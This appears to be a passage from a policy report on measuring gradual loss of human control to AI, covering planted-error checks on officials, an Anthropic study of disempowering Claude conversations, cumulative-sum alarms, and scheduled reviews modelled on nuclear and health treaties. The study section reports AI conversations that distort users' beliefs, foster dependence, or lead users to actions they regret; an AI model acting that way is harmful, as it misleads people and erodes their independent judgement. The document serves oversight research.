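Supervision is hard to verify from logs. The officials in the imaginary ministry sign benefit decisions in batches, so its logs would show that a person had reviewed every claim. An inspector could learn more from the time spent on each decision and from how often officials overrule the system, though a low rate of overruling may mean either that the system is usually right or that the officials have stopped looking. Planting errors would help to show which. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray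 scans to see whether the screener notices. If the ministry's officials caught 18 of 20 planted errors in one year and 6 of 20 three years later, their review would have weakened, even if the logs still showed that they had signed every decision.

### What people watch and whom they confide in

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring what proportion of widely consumed content people make. Video, music and news platforms know what is popular but often not how it was made. Most difficult cases combine human and AI work. Sharma and colleagues cite a report that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches, and a count by speaker would credit every such speech to a person. Human creators may also write to please the AI systems that recommend their work, so even a song made entirely by people could reflect a machine's selection. Platforms could ask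 a random sample of popular creators for drafts and working files, which would cost more than running detection software but be harder to fool.

Reliance on AI companions is easier to define but more private. AI companies hold the conversations and have to sort them into overlapping categories. In a study of how people use Claude, Anthropic describes conversations about trouble at work that can include advice on a colleague, career coaching and talk of clinical burnout. Surveys don't require reading private messages, but people may understate how much they depend on a chatbot.

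The existing figures are hard to interpret as a loss. Sharma and colleagues analysed 3,850 conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence on Claude, and in about a quarter of them the user's other sources of support had collapsed. Users who were strongly attached to the chatbot most often treated it as a substitute therapist, and next most often as a romantic partner. Some of these people may have withdrawn from friends because a chatbot was easier. Others may have had nobody to begin with, in which case a rise in the number of chatbot companions would partly reflect existing loneliness.

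### Evidence from Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues have the largest body of data on any of these questions. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person believes false things about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. They rated only the potential for each kind of harm because they could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values.

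The 1.5 million conversations came from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant ones such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of people's ratings. The first screen kept almost 90% of the conversations that belonged in the moderate or severe levels.

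Severe potential for distorting beliefs was the most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two were rarer, but each still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those on software, which accounted for roughly 40% of all use. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would mean 76,000 severe cases. The team also found users who had apparently adopted a false belief (0.048% of conversations) or regretted something Claude had led them to do (0.018%). The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report regret.

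The reported rise over time comes from different data. Anthropic does not keep ordinary conversations long enough to compare them over time, so the team used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The rates rose sharply around June 2025, though moderate and severe cases stayed below 10% of the sample. Conversations on personal subjects became more common, but the rates also rose within those subjects, so the change of subject cannot fully explain the increase. People who leave ratings are unusual, and the mix of people doing so may have changed. Users may also complain less about mistakes as models make fewer simple ones, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot identify the cause.

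Small classification errors also matter more when events are rare. The severe rate for beliefs implies about 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrongly gave that rating to one in every 2,000 harmless conversations. About 750 of the 1,140 would then be false positives. Agreement within one level does not rule out such an error rate. The researchers warn against treating their results as precise estimates, and their data cover one company's product and one conversation at a time.

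The study has a more basic limit as evidence about gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues deliberately exclude most loss of skill from their definition, because they consider someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation to be no worse off. By that standard, the ministry's officials might not count as disempowered, provided the regulations they sign match their values. But the prompts and rating scales are published, so other companies could run the same test. If several did so every quarter, governments would have comparable figures for at least one part of the problem.

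### Laws, courts and armies

Kulveit and colleagues suggest the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the rules they live under. Because governments publish their laws, researchers can count words, cross-references and exceptions, including in laws from decades before AI. But tax codes grew long without AI, and AI may well write more clearly than ministry lawyers. A statute could become shorter while fewer officials knew why it contained what it did. A better, more direct test would be to ask ordinary readers and junior officials, without AI tools, what a new regulation requires in ten cases.

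AI's role in courts, policy and security services is harder to observe. Courts could record which judgments began as AI drafts, and ministries could record who first proposed each option that reached the minister. A simple count of AI tools would be a poor indicator, because it would give a spelling checker the same weight as a tool that recommends sentences. Security services would refuse to publish most of the data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests following the same military systems over time, but says researchers first need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone.

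The most revealing political indicator may be whether votes still affect policy. Kulveit and colleagues mention how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. Inspectors could record a new government's five main domestic policy promises after an election and check two years later how far rules and budgets had moved toward them. Coalitions, courts and recessions also block promises, so poor results in one parliament would prove little. A long decline in how far governments fulfil their promises, across many countries and with no other obvious cause, would be much more worrying.

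### Measuring how well a society could cope

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon et al., 2025) offers a way to organise indicators like these by dividing a society's resilience to AI risks into three parts. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what helps immediately after a shock, such as emergency services. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, including training and security standards. Assessors choose measurable proxies for each part and can combine statistics with questionnaires to officials or outside experts.

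A trial on Australia, using public data about cyberattacks and about chemical and biological threats, found gaps in medical stockpiles and cybersecurity staffing. The team did not give Australia an overall score. It could not judge whether the results were good enough because there was no agreed ideal and there were no comparable scores for other countries. A body measuring human influence would face the same problem in its first year.

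Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control but left it out because the definitions were too undeveloped. They name over-reliance on AI and the loss of cognitive skills as subjects for later work. Adding them would require more than a new column, because the framework's examples of adaptive capacity include AI-driven threat prediction. A country could raise its score against cyberattacks by handing more of its defence to AI, and so lose some of the control the new column would measure. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to companies and AI agents. It tries to measure what each company adds to or takes from resilience, whereas the original assessed a whole country at one point in time.

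### An alarm for slow change

Each indicator needs a tolerance, a limit set in advance on how far it may drift from its baseline before someone must act. Gomez and colleagues borrow the idea from finance, where the Bank of England requires firms to state the point at which a disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. For the standing conditions in their test, they recommend agreeing on categories of harm, then monitoring continuously, and only then setting limits. They would count a sudden spike, a sustained rise or the crossing of a fixed level as a reason to report.

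The choice between those three matters a great deal when change is slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of parking appeals decided without human review has been steady at 10%, then starts rising by half a percentage point every quarter.

The simplest alarm, which sounds if the share rises two points in a quarter, never goes off because the share rises only half a point each quarter. A second alarm sounds when the share is two points above its average over the previous four quarters. That gap reaches 1.25 points in the fourth quarter and stays there, because the average then rises as fast as the share. After ten years the share would be 30%, and neither alarm would have sounded.

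A cumulative sum works differently. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954 for checking factory output, and it adds up small departures from a fixed baseline until they amount to something. Let x_t be the share in quarter t and S_t the running total, which starts at zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 10 − 0.25)

The 10 is the baseline, and the 0.25 is an allowance that keeps small fluctuations from accumulating. Taking the larger of the result and zero prevents a few good quarters from hiding a later rise. The alarm sounds when the total passes 2.

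| Quarter | Share without review | Rise in the quarter | Gap from previous four quarters | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 11.0% | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 11.5% | 0.5 | 1.125 | 2.25 (alarm) |
| 4 | 12.0% | 0.5 | 1.25 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 20.0% | 0.5 | 1.25 | 100 |

The cumulative sum sounds in the third quarter, when the share has risen by only 1.5 points.

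Such a sensitive rule needs good records. If the share also varied at random by about half a point a quarter, the standard theory predicts a false alarm roughly once in 80 years. If it varied by a full point, there would be one every four or five years. Finding out which applies takes several years of figures from before the change. Setting the baseline too low does more harm. If officials had recorded 9.5% when the true share was 10%, the total would grow by 0.25 every quarter, and the alarm would sound in the ninth quarter although nothing had changed. Setting it too high, at 10.5%, would delay the genuine alarm by only one quarter.

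A body would also have to decide whether to reset the baseline after an alarm. If it reset the baseline to 11.5% after the first alarm, the next would sound three quarters later at 13%, and so on, and each report would show only a small change since the last. Keeping the original 10% baseline alongside the new one would let readers see the total change.

### From an alarm to a declaration

An alarm of this kind should only start an inquiry, much as the Basel rule for bank buffers gives supervisors a guide they may depart from. A formal declaration by an international body needs stronger grounds. Four criteria seem worth debating.

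A persistence criterion would require an alarm to last for, say, eight quarters. This would filter out alarms caused by a pandemic that closed offices and shifted decisions to software for a year, and by most ordinary fluctuations in labour's share.

A breadth criterion would require alarms in at least two of the economy, culture and the state. Sahoo expects people's influence over all three to decline together, with each decline speeding up the others. While only one is declining, people may still be able to use the other two to correct it. The drawback is that a country whose government had quietly passed to machines would not meet the criterion until its economy or culture also triggered an alarm.

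A test of reversibility should compare how long recovery would take with how long it will remain possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the influence people have at a given moment from the chance that they lose it permanently. It treats surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. That definition is sensible, but it can't serve as the trigger for a declaration, because a body that waited for proof would be too late to restore people's influence. Suppose it takes two years to train someone to draft regulations, and a ministry's last experienced drafters, who would do the training, retire in three. The ministry then has one year to start training their replacements.

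One indicator is correlation, meaning whether many countries are losing control for the same reason. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity has historically been resilient because it has many parts that do not all fail in the same way. If 30 governments depend on two suppliers, or copy one another's staffing cuts, there may be none left with the working expertise to help the others. Purchasing records would show part of this correlation.

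The table applies the criteria to one ministry, to many, and to a severe worldwide recession.

| Criterion | The imaginary ministry alone, fifth year | Thirty governments with the same system | Worldwide recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Met | Met | Sometimes met |
| Breadth | Not met | Not met, if only the state is affected | Not met |
| Reversibility | Met once the last drafters leave | Met once the last drafters leave | Not met |
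| Correlation | Not met | Met | Met |

Requiring all four criteria for a declaration would exclude the case of the thirty governments. Requiring persistence and any two of the others would include it, while still excluding the single ministry and the recession. The second rule seems better, though three examples chosen to illustrate it hardly test it. It resembles the two-out-of-four rule in the health regulations, except that persistence is compulsory, because almost any indicator can give a misleading reading for a year.

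### Why the rule might fail

The hardest objection is that beneficial delegation looks the same as a slow loss of control. Countries depend on electricity persistently, in every part of life, and could not easily give it up, yet no sensible body would have declared an emergency over that. Counting decisions instead of dependence would exclude electricity, but it would still include tax software that settles millions of simple returns. Most taxpayers would hate to go back to doing without it. The same problem arises with individuals. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage* wondered how often chatbots give good advice that slowly wears away people's habit of deciding for themselves, and how anyone would score those conversations, which the commenter thought might even be the majority.

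Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as an open research question. A partial answer is to pair each measure of delegation with a test of whether officials still control the system. If ministers change the rules for parking appeals, the software's decisions should change as intended, and officials should be able to tell if they don't. Tax software passes if a new tax rate appears in every return the next year and auditors would catch it if it didn't. The test is weaker for advice, because a system that shapes what ministers want will appear to be under their control.

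Governments will also game any figure that carries consequences. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. If a treaty punished unreviewed decisions, the ministry could require an official to click on each one, and the unreviewed share would fall to zero within a week. Planted errors, surprise exercises and data held by outsiders would make cheating harder. So would using several indicators, since the time spent on each decision would fall sharply if a ministry raised its rate of human review without hiring anyone. Some governments would still satisfy the inspectors rather than keep people in charge, because it would be cheaper.

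The last objection is that the thresholds lack a scientific basis. Bank regulators could test their thresholds on past crises, which is impossible here, and Kulveit and colleagues treat finding the tipping points as research still to be done. In the example above, the limit of 2 and the allowance of 0.25 were chosen to balance early warning against false alarms, and they do not mark a point of danger. Judgment of this kind is acceptable for an alarm that only prompts an investigation, and the Bank of England likewise leaves firms to judge what disruption would be intolerable. It is much less acceptable for a declaration that would make governments spend money or give up useful software. A government facing such a declaration would be right to ask why the threshold is eight quarters and not twelve.

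Research could narrow the range of possible criteria, for example by measuring how quickly trained officials lose skills they stop using. It could not settle the choice entirely, because *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is right that assessing influence involves judging which forms of it matter and whose interests count. Gandhi and colleagues want the people affected to take part in such choices. Public participation would matter most where a national average hides a loss. For example, the share of decisions reviewed by a person could hold steady across a country while machines alone decided every claim from its poorest residents.

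## Adding scheduled review to crisis bodies

An indicator is of little use unless somebody collects it on a fixed date and reports it to people who can act on it. Hotlines and notification duties set no such date. But governments have added scheduled reviews to their emergency rules in nuclear safety and public health, and those reviews have run long enough to show what an AI crisis body might gain from copying them.

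### Nuclear reports that other countries read

The 1986 nuclear notification convention applies only after an accident. Governments took until 1994 to adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which applies between accidents. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land and obliges members to maintain, among other things, an independent regulator, enough trained staff and tested emergency plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) administers both treaties.

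Every member of the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) must report on how it has met each obligation, and members must meet at least every three years to review these reports. Under the calendar in the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024), countries submit their reports seven and a half months before the meeting, can put written questions to one another until four months before it, and must answer them by one month before it. At the two-week meeting in Vienna, each country presents its report to a group that includes both large nuclear powers and countries without reactors. The group questions the country and agrees by consensus on a written review, which includes problems to address before the next meeting. The secretariat organises the process but does not grade countries.

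According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), members asked one another 5,481 written questions in the round that ended in April 2026 and answered 96% of them on time. Thirteen of the 98 members submitted no report, and 11 did not attend the review meeting. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, so those gaps matter less than they seem to. Similar gaps would matter more in a review of dependence on AI, because a country can depend heavily on AI that it did not build.

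Members at the meeting also identified a problem much like the imaginary ministry's. They reported ageing workforces and difficulty passing expertise to the next generation. They also discussed the growing use of AI in work related to nuclear safety, and concluded that human oversight and competence remain essential for checking it. Both topics came up because countries had to describe their staff on a regular schedule, not because of an accident.

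For *Nuclear Safety* (2010), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed the convention's members. Nearly all of the 32 that replied thought the convention had strengthened safety. Representatives of China and Pakistan said it had influenced their countries to make their regulators more independent. But participants have reason to speak well of their own work. The convention also has no sanctions, and half of those replying said its lack of performance measures limited its usefulness.

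Eleven months after that audit, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant. A commission of the Japanese parliament later blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's operator. The convention requires members to keep regulators separate from those who promote nuclear power, but reviewers from other countries had read Japan's reports for more than a decade, through four review meetings, without correcting the lack of separation in Japan. A review that relies on governments' own reports can easily miss such collusion.

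The schedule has also slipped once, when members did not hold the meeting due in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and combined it with the next one in March 2023. The treaty allows three years between reviews, but almost six passed without one.

### Self-scores and outside scores in health

Besides setting a test for emergencies, the International Health Regulations require all 196 member states to report regularly on how well prepared they are. Countries currently grade themselves every year from level 1 to level 5 on 35 indicators, such as laboratory testing and early warning. WHO multiplies each level by 20 to give a score out of 100.

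*Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* describes how Sierra Leone decides its scores. Officials responsible for human health, animal health, the environment and national security meet for two or three days. Small groups propose a score for each indicator, with the evidence for it, and the whole workshop decides by consensus. The exercise probably does some good whatever the scores, because it brings together people who would have to cooperate in an outbreak.

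After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, several review panels concluded that countries' self-assessments were not necessarily accurate. Only 60 countries had submitted one in 2014. In 2016 WHO therefore introduced the Joint External Evaluation, which is voluntary. A country first grades itself, then a visiting team of outside experts discusses the evidence and helps produce a public report with scores and priorities. WHO recommends an evaluation every four or five years.

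Comparing the two sets of scores shows how generously governments grade themselves. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,445 pairs of scores from 93 countries that had completed both assessments in the same year. The self-scores averaged 13 points higher, though the gap narrowed from 20 points in 2016–17 to 6 points in 2022–23. Some of the early gap arose because the first questionnaire did not use the five levels, and some of the narrowing came from clearer definitions. The researchers work for WHO, which designed both tools, but earlier studies by outsiders also found that self-scores were higher.

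Governments can give themselves inflated scores without lying. Tsai and Turbat (2020), in *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations*, found that the gap tended to be larger in richer, more developed countries. They had expected it to be smaller in countries with strong civil liberties, where journalists and citizens can challenge official claims, but civil liberties made no clear difference once they allowed for development. They think experts in richer countries may read the standards differently. Bishowkarma and colleagues add that a government may count a capacity because it exists, while outsiders ask whether it works. The ministry would make the same mistake if it scored itself highly for human oversight because a named official signs every decision.

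Governments may also score themselves more honestly when they expect outside inspection. Tsai and Turbat found that self-scores fell on every item between 2016 and 2017, as the evaluations were spreading. They mention this explanation, but also that funding cuts may have reduced some countries' real capacity.

Outside scores may not measure the right thing. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) studied 91 countries and found that those with higher scores had fewer deaths from ordinary infectious diseases, after allowing for wealth, age and access to health care, but not fewer deaths from COVID-19. The evaluations mostly record whether policies and systems exist, whereas the pandemic tested how fast governments could expand them. *Are we prepared for the next pandemic?* recounts that an independent panel that reviewed the pandemic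 response wanted measures closer to "operational capacities in real-world stress situations". For AI, this is a reason to prefer exercises with the software switched off to questionnaires about policy.

WHO has never been able to treat antimicrobial resistance as an emergency, but the external evaluations grade countries on it. Across 55 countries, it was one of the two weakest of 48 indicators, with a median score of 1 out of 5, according to *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation*. The regulations can therefore cover a slow problem through routine review even when their emergency provisions exclude it, and adding a review indicator is much easier than redefining an emergency.

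Poor scores have few consequences, however. Fukuda-Parr (2022), in *When indicators fail*, calls the self-assessment an "invisible" measure, unlike indicators that shape policy. Governments amended the regulations in 2024 and created a committee to help with implementation, but the committee cannot punish anyone. The NUS Centre for International Law (2024) judged that the amendments work mainly through soft, consultative or voluntary means.

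### The opening at Bridgetown

Governments may soon have a chance to write scheduled review into an agreement on AI. On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the United Nations held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At its close, António Guterres called on governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

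Guterres's list of what the framework should contain covers shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that lack expertise, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Almost all of this concerns the models, and nothing on the list would show whether a ministry could still work without them. Yet Guterres also described the wider problem, "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states and governing institutions to a small number of companies and people. That differs from a loss of human influence to AI, since the companies' owners are people, but a government that can't work without its AI supplier has lost power to both the company and AI.

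The gradual loss of human control would fit best under Guterres's call, included in Xinhua's Chinese report, for countries to make their assessments comparable and use the same terms. A framework for comparable assessments of models could add a short set of indicators for institutions. The schedule is tight, with the second Global Dialogue due in May 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to carry the proposal through. The Trump administration's hostility to "global governance" makes American support unlikely, so a first version may have to start with willing countries.

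### A review that starts on a date

The design below combines the strongest parts of the two precedents and adds to them. Its first rule is that the review begins on a date written into the founding agreement, whether or not anything has happened. If members can't travel, they meet by video. An emergency can justify an extra meeting, but not cancelling the scheduled review.

| Date | Step | Who does it |
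|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Send the year's figures and self-scores | Each government |
| 31 March | Check the figures, publish them and list who sent nothing | Secretariat |
| 30 April | Put written questions to other members | Governments |
| Early June | Discuss all the figures and the year's inspection reports | All members |
| 30 June | Publish recommendations, each addressed to a named office | Secretariat |
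| 31 December | Act, or publish the reasons for not acting | The office named |

Five indicators would be enough to start with: labour's share of income, the share of decisions in a few public services that no person reviews, the share of planted errors that officials catch, how well randomly chosen officials do the work without AI, and how long each essential service could run if its main AI supplier stopped. Each country would measure changes from its first-year figures, using the cumulative alarm rule.

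The secretariat would need more independence than the one in Vienna, which serves the meeting but does not assess what countries write. It would choose its own examiners, send them to each member every two years and publish their scores beside the government's own. Suppose that in the third year the ministry gives itself 80 out of 100 for drafting without AI, because it has a manual and a list of trained staff. The examiners ask ten officials to draft a short regulation without AI, and award 40 because only three succeed. Readers would probably learn more from the 40-point difference than from either score.

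Scheduled review would require a modest staff. Visiting each of 30 members every two years means 15 visits a year. If six examiners spend two weeks on each visit, that takes 180 person-weeks a year, or roughly four full-time staff. If preparation and writing take three times as long as the visits, the total is about 16 full-time staff.

Recommendations would follow the "act or explain" rule that European financial regulators use, and the June meeting would begin with last year's replies. Nuclear reviews already work somewhat like this, since each country's report must respond to problems reviewers identified at previous meetings.

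The US-China dialogue needs a lighter version. Neither government would admit the other's examiners or hand over scores that revealed a weakness, but they could reserve an hour in every session to discuss slow change. Each side would describe one civilian service in which AI drafts or makes decisions, explain how it checks that officials can still do the work, and report what had changed since the previous session. They would exchange methods but not national results. The chairs should take this item first, since discussion of a recent incident would probably use up the available time.

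The two leaders have already given their officials a reason to start. If both countries intend to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, each needs a way to tell whether people are really weighing those decisions or only signing off on them. Timing how long reviewers take and planting errors to see whether they catch them would work as well in a benefits office as in a military headquarters, and the civilian case is much easier to discuss. The governments have not published a full agenda for the dialogue, so adding an item now should be easier than adding one after officials have settled into a routine.

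### One body or two

The main argument for keeping assessment separate from a hotline is that a hotline needs secrecy and speed, while assessment needs time and public findings. The American officers who nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false AI report would probably not have told Beijing if they had known a public report would follow. But assessment findings lose most of their influence if nobody outside government can read them.

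The nuclear convention suggests that the difference is smaller than it looks. Its debates are confidential, and about two-thirds of the members that answered the GAO survey did not want the public to watch them, but most wanted more of the results made public. Since 2017 the secretariat has published each country's report within 90 days of the meeting unless the country objects. Governments could likewise discuss AI indicators in private and publish the figures.

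A more serious worry is that a merged body's staff would neglect the slow task whenever a crisis came. Sahoo's argument that crises draw analysts away from long-term work supports this worry, although it rests on a model. The nuclear meeting that members missed in 2020 and the health evaluations, of which WHO managed only three between January 2021 and June 2022, are weaker evidence about how to divide responsibilities, because travel restrictions would have stopped a separate review body too.

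A separate review body might survive a crisis untouched and still be ignored. Health self-assessment attracted little attention until Ebola, when governments wanted to know why the world had been unprepared. Reformers had something to strengthen because the assessment belonged to the same regulations as the emergency rules. A free-standing institute that measured officials' drafting skills would have no such link to what ministers worry about, and ministers would not already know its staff from the last emergency.

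The better arrangement is probably one organisation with two offices, as at the IAEA, where the same department administers the notification convention and the safety reviews. Each office would have its own protected budget and staff, its own secrecy rules and a name that accurately describes its work. Incident records would pass to the review office after a year, with sensitive details removed. In return, the review office would give the emergency office a list of suppliers that several countries depend on, so that it has the list before an outage.

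Adding scheduled review to the crisis body itself doesn't fit the US-China channel, which has no organisation behind it. The review should take place in the two governments' dialogue, without the duty officers who answer the hotline. If the two governments later joined a wider body, they would have little reason to merge their hotline into it, because much of the hotline's value comes from having only two parties.

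### If change comes faster than the reviews

Some forecasters now expect AI to match human experts at nearly everything within a few years. In Sahoo's simulations, the point of no return is 15 to 20 years away. A three-year review cycle might work at the slower pace but would fail at the faster one. If the ministry's first review came in the third year, the second would come in the sixth, after the last people who could draft without AI had retired.

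Yearly reviews with quarterly figures do better, though still not well enough. In the parking appeals example, the cumulative alarm sounded after three quarters, or nine months. If it then takes three months to collect and check the figures, one month to write a recommendation and six for the government to reply, the reply comes 19 months after the change began. That leaves more than three years if the whole change takes five years, but only five months if it takes two, far less than the two years it might take to train someone to draft regulations.

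Shorter deadlines help a little. Requiring a reply within two months would cut the total to 15 months. But if change is rapid, it is more important to take precautions before any alarm. Members could agree that every ministry adopting AI for a core task will keep a minimum number of people practising that task by hand. The reviews would then check whether ministries had done so, which doesn't require forecasting the speed of AI. Members might also agree on stronger precautions that begin automatically when an alarm persists, unless a government publicly opts out. The ozone treaties' adjustment procedure shows that governments sometimes accept rules that take effect without fresh ratification.

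Very rapid change would also be more likely to cause sudden failures, which the emergency office exists to handle. But if AI changed too fast for yearly reviews and too smoothly to cause an outage, this design would do little beyond keeping a record.

### Competition and refusal

Monitoring does not remove the pressure that drives disempowerment. A firm that knows it has become dependent on AI would still lose customers by giving it up, even if its score were published. Governments face less pressure, particularly over cheap precautions. If the ministry once employed 200 drafters and keeps 20 to preserve their skills, it gives up a tenth of the possible savings on salaries, and no rival ministry takes its work. The design is therefore better suited to protecting the state than the economy, where reviewers could record a falling labour share but would have no comparable precaution to recommend.

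Buyers have more influence than reviewers. At Bridgetown, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that a buyer's ability to cut off an AI model should be "a condition of the sale". In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. If many large buyers imposed the same condition, suppliers would gain less by ignoring it, because they could not sell to those buyers without meeting it. Both ideas are still proposals, and someone would also have to check whether a buyer could manage after cutting off its supplier. The exercises in the review would supply that evidence.

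Governments may also refuse to let anyone review their institutions. In health, the record on mild forms of review is fairly encouraging, as the number of countries sending self-assessments rose from 60 in 2014 to 184 in 2021. External evaluation has spread more slowly, and only two of the 108 evaluations that Bishowkarma and colleagues studied were in the Americas. A sensible order would be to make the yearly figures compulsory, leave external evaluation visits voluntary at first, and publish the names of countries that have never had one. The governments most dependent on AI might well be the last to volunteer, which would make the average among volunteers look better than the world average.

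A refusal to report is still easier to see when reports are due on a fixed date than when they are due only after a triggering event. If the deadline is 31 January, a missing form is public by the end of March, and journalists and opposition parties can ask about it.

Governments should add the review even if they will accept only the yearly figures at first. The figures could not force a ministry to keep its drafters, but voters and parliaments could use them to see changes while they could still be reversed.
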